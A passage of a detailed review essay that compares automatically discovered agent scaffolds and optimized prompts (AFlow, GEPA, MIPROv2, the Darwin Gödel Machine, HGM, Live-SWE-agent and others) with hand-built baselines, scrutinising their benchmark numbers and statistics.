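| One direct call | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 48.8% | 62.7% |
| Vote of five | 50.4% | 63.5% |
| Meta Agent Search | 35.4% | 63.0% |
| AFlow | 56.2% | 68.6% |

Chain-of-thought gained almost nothing over a direct call in one paper and 14 points in the other. The wording of the prompt or the way the program extracted answers could produce such a difference, which is more than twice AFlow's lead over majority voting in either paper. The plain chain-of-thought baseline in *AgentFactory* even scored higher than the discovered workflow in *AFlow*. AFlow's lead over majority voting is still fairly stable, at 5.8 points in one paper and 5.1 in the other.

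Meta Agent Search's results differ greatly between two papers. In *AFlow*, it averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, below the 72.8 of a single direct call. Something probably went wrong in that run, because the search normally has chain-of-thought in its archive and could have returned it. In *AgentFactory*, with GPT-4o-mini, it beat majority voting on six of eight benchmarks, tied on DROP and lost by half a point on MATH.

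In *AgentFactory*, too, majority voting was weaker than another hand-built design, Reflexion, which got three rounds. Reflexion was also one of the published agents in Kapoor and colleagues' HumanEval comparison. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat Meta Agent Search on four benchmarks, lost on three and tied on one. AFlow beat Reflexion in 12 of 16 comparisons across the two models, but never by more than 3.5 points. These margins are much smaller than the ones over chain-of-thought, and the paper does not describe any tuning of Reflexion to the benchmarks.

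### How many answers did the vote get?

Hu and colleagues, *AFlow* and *AgentFactory* all used five samples for majority voting. None of them adjusted that number to match what the discovered workflows used.

The discovered workflows often used more model calls than majority voting. Hu and colleagues print the code of a "peer review" agent from the GPQA search. Four copies of the model answer the question in different expert roles, each answer receives three critiques, every copy revises its answer, and a last call makes the decision. This takes 21 calls per question, against five for the vote. Other discovered workflows use fewer calls. One from the maths search takes three, which describe the problem in visual terms, check the description and then solve the problem.

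The majority vote in AFlow was handicapped in a different way, because Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where repeated samples tend to agree. Voting beat a single chain-of-thought answer by only 1.3 points on average. The search could write different prompts for different calls, which produces variety even at temperature 0. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ready-made operators in an experiment on GSM8K, the optimizer built a structure on its own that combined several answers, much like majority voting. It scored 93.1%, slightly above the best hand-built baseline's 92.8%.

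*AgentFactory* reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, a majority vote over five samples cost $1.43 to run, AFlow's workflows cost $2.13 and those from Meta Agent Search cost $2.37. The money spent on either set of workflows would have paid for a vote over seven to ten samples, depending on how the price grows with the number of samples. The larger vote probably would not have changed the ranking, because going from one sample to five raised the score on GSM8K only from 91.8% to 91.9% and lowered it on DROP and MedQA.

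That still leaves open what happens when the vote has enough samples, the samples vary, and the task suits voting.

### A vote of ten against three searches

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares scaffolds found by automated search with two hand-written majority votes, one over five samples and one over ten. The test is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can differ widely. All methods used GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model from 2025. Each scaffold could make at most ten model calls per question, the same limit as the ten-sample vote.

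They compared three ways of searching. Meta Agent Search ran for 30 rounds and could use up to 90 evaluations, because it may test a design again after fixing an error. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary method that modifies earlier programs, tested about 60 scaffolds in 75 rounds. The third method, which was deliberately crude, sent a strong model the same request repeatedly without showing it any earlier attempt or score, then tested 50 of the resulting scaffolds and kept the best. All three methods scored their candidates on the 2024 competition, running every question three times. The final test was the 2025 competition, held after GPT-4.1-nano's training cutoff.

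The scaffolds from all three searches scored below majority voting on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two competitions, while that of majority voting fell by about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain majority voting's drop. The scaffolds' additional drop comes from selecting them by noisy scores on a few questions.

The crude method did as well as ShinkaEvolve. After repeating the test ten times, Gideoni and colleagues estimated a 49% chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the crude method's. El and colleagues found similar results on other benchmarks. In both experiments, a meta-agent that had no access to its earlier discoveries did about as well as one that could build on them, or better.

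Gideoni and colleagues then repeated the crude search, but tested the most promising scaffolds further before selecting one. The resulting scaffold was better than any the standard searches had found, and it performed as well as the vote of ten.

The searches could have returned the vote of ten, since it makes ten calls and takes a few lines of code, so a perfect search would never have done worse. The standard searches failed to identify a good design, and even the careful search found nothing clearly better than the vote, which a person can write in minutes. On this task, then, the hand-built design beat or tied the automatically designed ones with almost no design effort and the same limit on inference.

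This result shouldn't be extended to every kind of question, because it comes from one competition, one small model and a task almost ideally suited to voting. On DROP, going from one sample to five added only 0.2 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment and 0.3 in *AFlow*, so even a very large vote would be unlikely to close the 15-point gap that Hu and colleagues reported. El and colleagues also found a gain of 7 or 8 points on DROP with every version of the search. The discovered workflows must be doing something there that voting doesn't do. They may check answers better, or they may simply use a prompt that gets the model to give its answer in the form that scores best on F1. A person who had seen the same graded answers might have found that too, but none of these studies gave anyone the chance to try.

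## Do prompt optimizers beat prompts written by experts?

A prompt optimizer searches for better wording without changing the scaffold's control code. People can compete with it on fairly equal terms, because anyone who can read a model's mistakes can rewrite a prompt. A few researchers have timed somebody doing so. Optimizers often beat one-line prompts by ten points or more, but their results are mixed against prompts that a skilled person has worked on.

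### How MIPROv2 works

DSPy is a framework for writing programs that make one or more model calls. The programmer specifies what each call receives and returns, and an optimizer can then tune the prompts. MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimizers, tunes each prompt's instructions together with a few demonstrations, which are example inputs with their outputs (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026). *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as MIPRO. It has four steps.

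1. Run the program on training questions and keep the runs whose final answers score well. The inputs and outputs of each call in those runs become candidate demonstrations, so nobody has to write them.
2. Give another model a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of these demonstrations, and have it write several candidate instructions for each call.
3. Pick one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every call, and score the combination on a small random batch of questions. Repeat this many times, using a statistical model of the earlier scores to favour choices that have done well.
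4. At regular intervals, score the combination with the best average so far on the whole training set. Return the one with the highest full score.

The statistical model saves a lot of computation. A program with two calls, each with ten candidate instructions and ten sets of demonstrations, has 10,000 possible combinations, far too many to test one by one.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as the base model. The table shows scores on test questions, averaged over five runs. HoVer requires finding the Wikipedia articles relevant to a claim, Iris is a flower classification task, and Heart Disease asks for a yes-or-no diagnosis. In the conditional version of HotpotQA, the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date, a place or something else.

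| Task | Not optimized | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA, conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Heart Disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Some of these gains are large because the starting prompt was very bad. On Heart Disease, the program scored 26.8% before optimization, while random guessing would score about 50%. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues explain that their starting instruction gave no diagnostic criteria. A score that far below chance also suggests that the scoring program rejected many answers because of their format, which an engineer would probably have noticed after reading a few outputs.

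People also had to write the formatting rules into the seed prompt for the conditional version of HotpotQA. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues say their optimizers have limited ability to infer such rules without a handwritten seed.

### How GEPA works

MIPRO uses only scores to learn which of its candidates work. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that the record of a failed run contains much more information than its score, and that a language model can read that record. They measure their optimizer's budget in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the program on one task, including scoring.

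1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the seed prompt on the validation set.
2. Choose a prompt to revise.
3. Run it on a small batch of feedback tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler error.
4. Show these records to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt for one of the calls.
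5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If its score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.
6. When the rollouts run out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Step 2 chooses from a Pareto set, meaning the prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation task, after removing any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, prompt A solves tasks 1 to 7 and prompt B solves tasks 6 to 10. A search that always revised the highest-scoring prompt would ignore B, although B solves three tasks that A cannot. GEPA chooses each prompt in proportion to the number of tasks on which it has the top score, alone or tied, so it revises A with probability 7/12 and B with probability 5/12. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points over the seed prompt,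 compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues report these averages over six benchmarks in reading, mathematics, fact-checking, following instructions and protecting private information.

| Base model | Seed prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, most of them only to rank candidates on the validation set. It needed 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best prompt. A person could read 79 records in a day or two, so comparing GEPA with a human given similar feedback seems feasible.

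The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38.0 to 69.0. The program searches Wikipedia twice, and the seed prompt for the second search was a single sentence telling the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's prompt adds that the first search usually covers only part of what the question is about, and instructs the model to use the second to look for what is missing. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The program's designer presumably knew this already but didn't include it in the seed prompt, so part of the 31-point gain comes from adding the missing instruction.

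*GEPA* mainly compares its optimizer with the starting prompt, other optimizers, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. These comparisons are good evidence that GEPA is a better optimizer than MIPROv2, but they don't measure how well a prompt written by an expert would have performed.

### Who wrote the human prompt?

Some papers include a prompt described as expert or manual, but the label can be misleading. The "Expert Organized Prompt" baseline in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) is the prompt that the optimization starts from. The paper also reports the best of three runs on only 100 test examples, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

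*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares optimized prompts with manual "starter" prompts for automatic evaluators, which are meant to judge cases as human specialists would. Optimization raised one evaluator's accuracy from 77.8% to 82.0% and another's from 58.1% to 73.0%. For a third, the starter prompt scored 68.9%, which was worse than always giving the most common label, and the optimized prompt scored 88.9%. The paper presents this as a risk of manual prompt engineering, but it is at least as much a risk of using a first draft, since checking the starter prompt once against the labelled cases would have exposed the problem.

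A somewhat fairer comparison comes from *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025). People expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines, using guidelines and reasoning from their calibration sessions, while MIPRO expanded it to about 40. Scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The manual prompt raised Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 0.29 to 0.35, Sonnet 3.7 from 0.62 to 0.71, and Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking from 0.76 to 0.85. MIPRO's gains were 0.44, 0.24 and 0.02. If these are also measured from the one-line prompt, MIPRO's prompt did much better on the first two models, and the manual prompt did better on the thinking model, which had the highest score with the one-line prompt.

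### An expert's twenty hours

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff et al., 2024) describes the best-documented contest. Schulhoff, who wrote a widely used guide to prompting, tried to get GPT-4 to detect "entrapment" in posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment, the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, is an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff could use 121 of them, with their labels, and the team kept the other 100 for testing.

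He worked for about 20 hours and recorded 47 steps. At first, the model gave mental health advice instead of a label, so he switched to another version of GPT-4. His best prompt contained ten examples with reasoning and reached an F1 of 0.53 on the development posts. It also contained an email about the project, which he had accidentally pasted in twice. Removing the second copy lowered the score to 0.45, as did replacing the names in the email. Some of that drop is noise, because the same prompt's score could change by 0.04 between runs.

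The team then ran DSPy for 16 iterations on the same development posts. The optimizer was older than MIPROv2 and only chose demonstrations. The best resulting prompt reached an F1 of 0.548 on the test posts, where the paper reports that it did much better than Schulhoff's prompts. His score of 0.53 comes from the development posts, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.548.

Here the optimizer did beat an expert who had plenty of time and the same labelled examples, but the result comes from one person's work on one task, and the test was small. The DSPy prompt's reported precision and recall (0.385 and 0.952) correspond to finding 20 of 21 entrapment posts, with 32 false alarms. Missing two more posts would have lowered its F1 from 0.55 to 0.51, and flagging every post would have scored 0.35. The expert and the optimizer also used different versions of GPT-4.

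Schulhoff also made the mistake of telling the model to accept only explicit statements of entrapment, an instruction the DSPy prompt didn't include. Clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. Talking to those experts at the start might have helped him more than another 20 hours of testing, and the paper recommends that prompt engineers work closely with people who know the subject.

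### Two hours against four minutes

*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) also timed a person, this time on a commercial system. The task was to improve the descriptions that help a production agent choose the right tool. An applied scientist took 120 minutes to tune the descriptions for one of the agent's skills in the usual way, by writing a version, running a regression test, looking at the failures and editing. An automated pipeline produced comparable descriptions in 3.8 minutes.

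Automated and manual prompt tuning performed about equally across nine skills. The average F1 was 0.20% lower with repeated automated optimization than with manual tuning, and 0.12% lower with a single automated rewrite. Both differences are well below the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.78%.

The time saving is impressive, though it comes from one person and one skill, and the 3.8 minutes presumably exclude the time spent building the pipeline. But it doesn't show that the optimizer would have won if it had also been given two hours. Extra time would probably have made little difference, since the repeated optimization did no better than the single rewrite.

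### Strong prompts and newer models

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested two optimizers on two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The optimizers were GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed in front of the task. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither optimizer found any improvement. They therefore started the main experiment from a one-line prompt, to leave more room for improvement.

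Even then, the results depended on the task. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen and from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek improved mainly by giving complete final answers that the scoring program could read. On HotpotQA, GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged for Qwen, and its new prompt for DeepSeek scored slightly lower than the seed on held-out questions. SkillOpt raised Qwen's F1 from 62.0 to 77.6 on the questions used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on held-out questions.

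Giummarra and colleagues provide a rough formula for the inflation in a search winner's score. With k candidates no better than the seed and n questions, the apparent gain is about

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between candidate and seed on a single question. For GEPA's run with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, k was 9, n was 100 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The gain that GEPA saw was only 1.3 points, so it was no reason to expect a better prompt.

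This result looks very different from the 31-point gain on HotpotQA in *GEPA*. The newer models are one possible reason. Another is that Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the answer, which left less to explain in a prompt than in *GEPA*, where the program had to find its sources in Wikipedia.

*MAGE* (2026) reports that a fixed chain-of-thought prompt, a standard human technique, scored 70.0% on mathematics, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt, and beat every optimizer that works by reflecting on mistakes. GEPA had only 30 training examples, so a few similar failures pushed its prompt towards a narrow strategy that didn't work on the 50 held-out questions. MIPROv2 started from a chain-of-thought program and fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, a drop much smaller than the reported variation of 8 to 11 points.

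GEPA can also run out of budget before it finds a better prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared several optimizers under a small budget, and the prompts GEPA returned had a median length of five words, presumably because it often kept the seed prompt.

Newer models can still benefit from better prompts. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write database queries and Python functions, and its optimizer improved pass@1 by 7.6 points over the seed. All the offline optimizers had the same seed and training data and nearly the same number of rollouts, so the comparison between them is fair, but no person took part.

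### Moving a prompt to another model

If an optimized prompt works only on one model, its owner has to repeat the optimization whenever a better model comes out. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer by using the ones GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain from optimizing for GPT-4.1 mini directly. Nearly all of the gain carried over on HotpotQA, but only about a fifth did on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

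*Beyond the Answer* (2026) compares GEPA's final prompts with a handwritten chain-of-thought prompt on two benchmarks. GEPA's prompts did better on both with DeepSeek-V3.2, apparently the model used in the optimization. With GPT-5.4-mini, they did better on one and tied on the other. The handwritten prompt did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks and with GLM 5 on algebra. *Beyond the Answer* concludes that optimization is highly specific to the model, but the evidence is weak. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each benchmark had 36 questions, so GEPA's lead with DeepSeek would be one question on each.

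### People and optimizers together

Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that combining prompt optimization with manual prompt writing worked best. They tested the prompt that DSPy produced, both unedited and with small manual changes. Their conclusion is a sensible suggestion rather than a finding, because they used only 100 test posts.

The combination needs reliable labels to work. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote and revised prompts that made a model rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They could see the model's labels but had no correct ones to check them against. After four or more rounds, only 9 of the 20 had improved the accuracy of the labels. Optimizing their prompts with DSPy helped in some cases, but it wasn't reliable with the few labels that the participants had checked themselves. If a study gives the optimizer hundreds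 of correct labels and the human author none, the result may therefore reflect the value of labels more than who writes better prompts.

People who write prompts often have a language model's help too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agents and found that 34% used prompts written entirely by hand, 45% used prompts people drafted with a model's help, and only 9% used a prompt optimizer. An expert who had to write without a model would therefore have less help than the developers of nearly half of those agents.

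## Do self-improving coding agents beat established coding scaffolds?

Unlike a prompt optimizer, a self-improving coding agent can change its whole scaffold, because the scaffold is software and the agent is built to edit software. Each version can also write the next one, so an agent that gets better at programming should get better at improving itself. Researchers have reported gains of 30 points or more over the starting scaffold. But where there is also a score for a good hand-built scaffold on the same base model, the scaffold found by searching on SWE-bench tasks scored within two points of it.

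### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical coding agent, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. Hu, Lu and Clune, who created Meta Agent Search, also worked on the DGM. Its agents modify themselves, whereas in Meta Agent Search one fixed meta-agent writes every design.

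The seed has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other can only show or overwrite a whole file, so changing one line with it means writing out the entire file again. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. Choose a parent from the archive of agents.
2. Give another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, together with its patch, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue.
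3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the top two of the archive, test it on another 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

The choice in step 1 depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

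w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the search still picks the second agent about half as often as the first. It can therefore return to designs that looked poor at first. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

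Showing the hidden tests to o1 risks getting the answers written into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to avoid fixes for particular repositories. They also read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised answers.

### Fifty per cent against fifty-one

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, DGM raised the score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. If its patch was empty or changed only test files, it rejected the patch and tried again, making up to three attempts in total. After later changes, it produced several solutions and used a model to choose among them.

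The paper's appendix gives a comparison score for OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, a hand-built coding agent formerly called OpenDevin. In April 2025 it was the best open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced. With the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks and 53.0% of the full 500. On the 200 tasks, OpenHands solved 102 and the self-improving agent solved 100, a difference far too small to separate the two designs. The Agentless-style pipeline that Yang and colleagues list for this model scored about the same, at 50.8% on the full benchmark.

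Both scores may be inflated. DGM used these 200 tasks to guide its search and picked its winning agent by its score on them, so the 50.0% is probably a little too high. OpenHands's developers could also test their agent on this public benchmark as often as they liked. The tasks are also narrow, since 153 of the 200 come from one project, the web framework Django, and the rest from two others.

Zhang and colleagues call their agent comparable to the best open-source design and say that closed-source products still scored higher, and both statements fit the evidence. The result is impressive because the search reached the level of a well-developed human design from a very crude start. The search took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, but nobody has recorded what OpenHands cost to design.

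The agent also outperformed the seed with other models. On the same 200 tasks, scores rose from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the seed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older, weaker model, which suggests that the seed was limiting both models.

### Aider and the Polyglot benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, using o3-mini to solve the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225. The seed scored about the same on both sets, so the winner probably scored seven points higher on the smaller set because it was selected for its performance there.

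The hand-built agent in the comparison was Aider, an open-source program for writing code with a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that the discovered agent "far surpasses" Aider, whose score they show as a line on a graph. They say people had developed Aider and tested it against the Polyglot benchmark for over a year. This can't be right, because Aider (2024) announced Polyglot as a new benchmark on 21 December, about five months before the DGM paper appeared. People had worked on Aider for longer, but not with this benchmark as a target.

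The test also used different rules from the ones Aider normally runs under. On Aider's own leaderboard, which ranks language models rather than scaffolds, a model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second attempt. The second attempt raises the share of exercises solved by GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, from 52.0% to 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and no test results because they considered this closer to real programming. The rule was the same for both sides, but DGM had 80 rounds to adapt to it and Aider had none. The win shows that the search beat a popular tool, but it is weak evidence of what Aider's developers could have built for these rules.

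Zhang and colleagues checked whether DGM had learned something general or merely adapted to its search tasks. The results are mixed.

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | Seed | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

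The first row is the best evidence for general improvement, because the agent from the SWE-bench run did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there. An agent evolved mainly on Python exercises also did well in other languages and beat Aider. The two rows for Claude are evidence against general improvement. Each gain is about three exercises out of 225, although Zhang and colleagues read them as a sign that the improvements generalise across models. Claude already scored more than twice as high as o3-mini in the unmodified seed, so the search may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had with that seed and Claude didn't.

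### SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published shortly before DGM, chooses parents by a simpler rule than DGM does. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA's loop in its survey of earlier systems. After each evaluation, the best agent so far becomes the meta-agent. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies the result.

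SICA's reported gain is even larger than DGM's. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands also scored 53%, but on the full benchmark. The matching scores don't show that the two agents perform equally well, because a random subset can be easier or harder than the whole.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, later compared SICA and DGM with their own new search, HGM, starting all three from DGM's two-tool seed. GPT-5 made the edits, and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The seed solved 24 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while the best agents solved 30 with SICA, 32 with DGM and 34 with HGM. SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half of its budget, so it might have scored higher without them. The ranking was the same on Polyglot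 with a smaller open model, but differences of two tasks are weak evidence that one search is better than another. All three clearly improved on the seed, but the experiment did not include a hand-built scaffold.

HGM assumes that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so it scores each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its two children solve 7 and 8. A's clade has solved 12 of 30 tasks and B's has solved 19 of 30, so HGM would usually expand B, even though A's own score is higher.

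HGM chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent and picking the agent with the highest draw. Each number comes from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)), where s and f are the numbers of tasks that the agent's clade has solved and failed. Draws for a clade with few results vary widely, so its agents sometimes get picked. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which makes the choices less random towards the end. After every task, HGM also decides whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one. DGM, by contrast, finishes a whole batch of tests on each new agent, even when the early results are poor.

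Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's criterion predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On the 60 tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM's clade score, 0.44 for SICA's criterion and 0.29 for DGM's. Those correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results. With equal weights, they are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so HGM's lead is much smaller.

### HGM against human designs

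Wang and colleagues then ran a larger search to compare HGM with human designers. They removed the file-editing tool from the seed, leaving only the shell, and searched on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5 mini. After 8,000 single-task tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They report that this beat every human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used GPT-5 mini.

HGM's agent has a small lead over mini-SWE-agent. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists mini-SWE-agent's score with GPT-5 mini as 59.8%. HGM's agent scored 1.6 points higher, a difference of eight tasks, on the same tasks that had guided its search.

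The comparison on SWE-bench Lite is fairer, because 207 of its 300 tasks don't appear in SWE-bench Verified and so played no part in the search. On those tasks, with all agents using GPT-5 mini, HGM's seed solved 34.8%, its discovered agent 40.1%, and the hand-built SWE-agent 39.6%. By these percentages, the discovered agent solved 83 tasks, about 11 more than its seed, so the improvement from the search carried over to unseen tasks. But SWE-agent solved 82, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they say the discovered agent outperforms it, and their title's claim of human-level development is more accurate.

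They also ran the discovered agent with GPT-5 and compared it with SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, the best entry on the leaderboard. On the unseen tasks, the discovered agent scored 48.8% and SWE-agent scored 48.3%. Since the base models differ, this result can't show which scaffold is better. The same problem affects their comparison on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite, where an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex mini scored 27.0% and the leaderboard's previous best was 24.7%.

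Darzi and colleagues measured more carefully how much such a search gains, though not how it compares with an established scaffold. They used HGM's rule for choosing parents, kept 145 Polyglot exercises and 100 HumanEval+ problems out of the search, and repeated every search twelve times. Their seed writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once.

| Base model | Held-out set | Seed | Best of 96 early edits | After HGM-style search |
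|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% |

The average gain is between 3.7 and 6.6 points. In three of the four rows, a batch of early edits, all within two steps of the seed, achieved about half of the gain or more. The longer search adds something, but the gains are much smaller than DGM's 30 points.

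### Making tools during the task

Live-SWE-agent lets the model write its own tools as scripts while it works on a task, with no search beforehand. Xia, who had earlier led the work on Agentless, and his colleagues built it by adding instructions and examples for this to mini-SWE-agent's opening prompt. They also added a short message after every step that prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

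The model uses this freedom to write practical scripts. One edits files and prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't there. The usual shell command, sed, reports success even if it has changed nothing, so the model can continue as if it had fixed the bug. Another script displays library records in a binary format that the model couldn't otherwise read, which was useful for just one issue.

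Here the seed is also the baseline, and a strong one. These scores cover all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt each.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

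Gains of three to five points on all four models are unlikely to be luck, although a three-point gain on 500 tasks could be for any one model. Xia and colleagues reused published baseline scores where they could, so small differences in setup may account for part of the gap. This result is still some of the best evidence that an agent can improve on a good hand-built scaffold.

It is less clear that automated design deserves the credit. People decided that the model should make tools, wrote the instructions and examples, and found that the reminder after each step was necessary. The model then designed the tools, but no program proposed alternative scaffolds or used scores to choose among them. Live-SWE-agent could just as well count as a new hand-built scaffold that combines mini-SWE-agent with a better prompt.

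If so, that prompt did better than the searches. On the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, apparently also with GPT-5 mini. HGM solved 56.7% and DGM 53.3%, even though both searches had used those tasks to improve their agents. But both started from the two-tool seed, so some of the difference comes from Live-SWE-agent's better starting point.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

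One of the most recent papers, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest gain. It argues that earlier systems waste most of the evidence in their archives because each edit responds to one agent's failure on one task. Its search method, MGM, keeps that kind of edit and adds two others. It can show an agent its records from two different tasks, to reveal a weakness common to both. It can also show a failing agent how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The failing agent then has to work out what the other did differently and build that into its own code, rather than copy the other's code.

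With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, MGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it is also useful to a model it didn't evolve with. According to Darzi and colleagues, MGM also reached 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks with the Qwen model. That score is not comparable with HGM's 56.7% because the base models are different.

A 42-point gain from a seed that already solved half the exercises is remarkable and doesn't fit the pattern of modest gains from decent seeds, but the two scores may not come from the same tasks. Solving 210 of 225 exercises gives 93.3%, but no whole number out of 225 gives 50.8%. Solving 30 out of 59 would give 50.8%, and Liu and colleagues note that one of the Polyglot results they plot comes from a subset of about that size. The 50.8% could also be an average over several runs.

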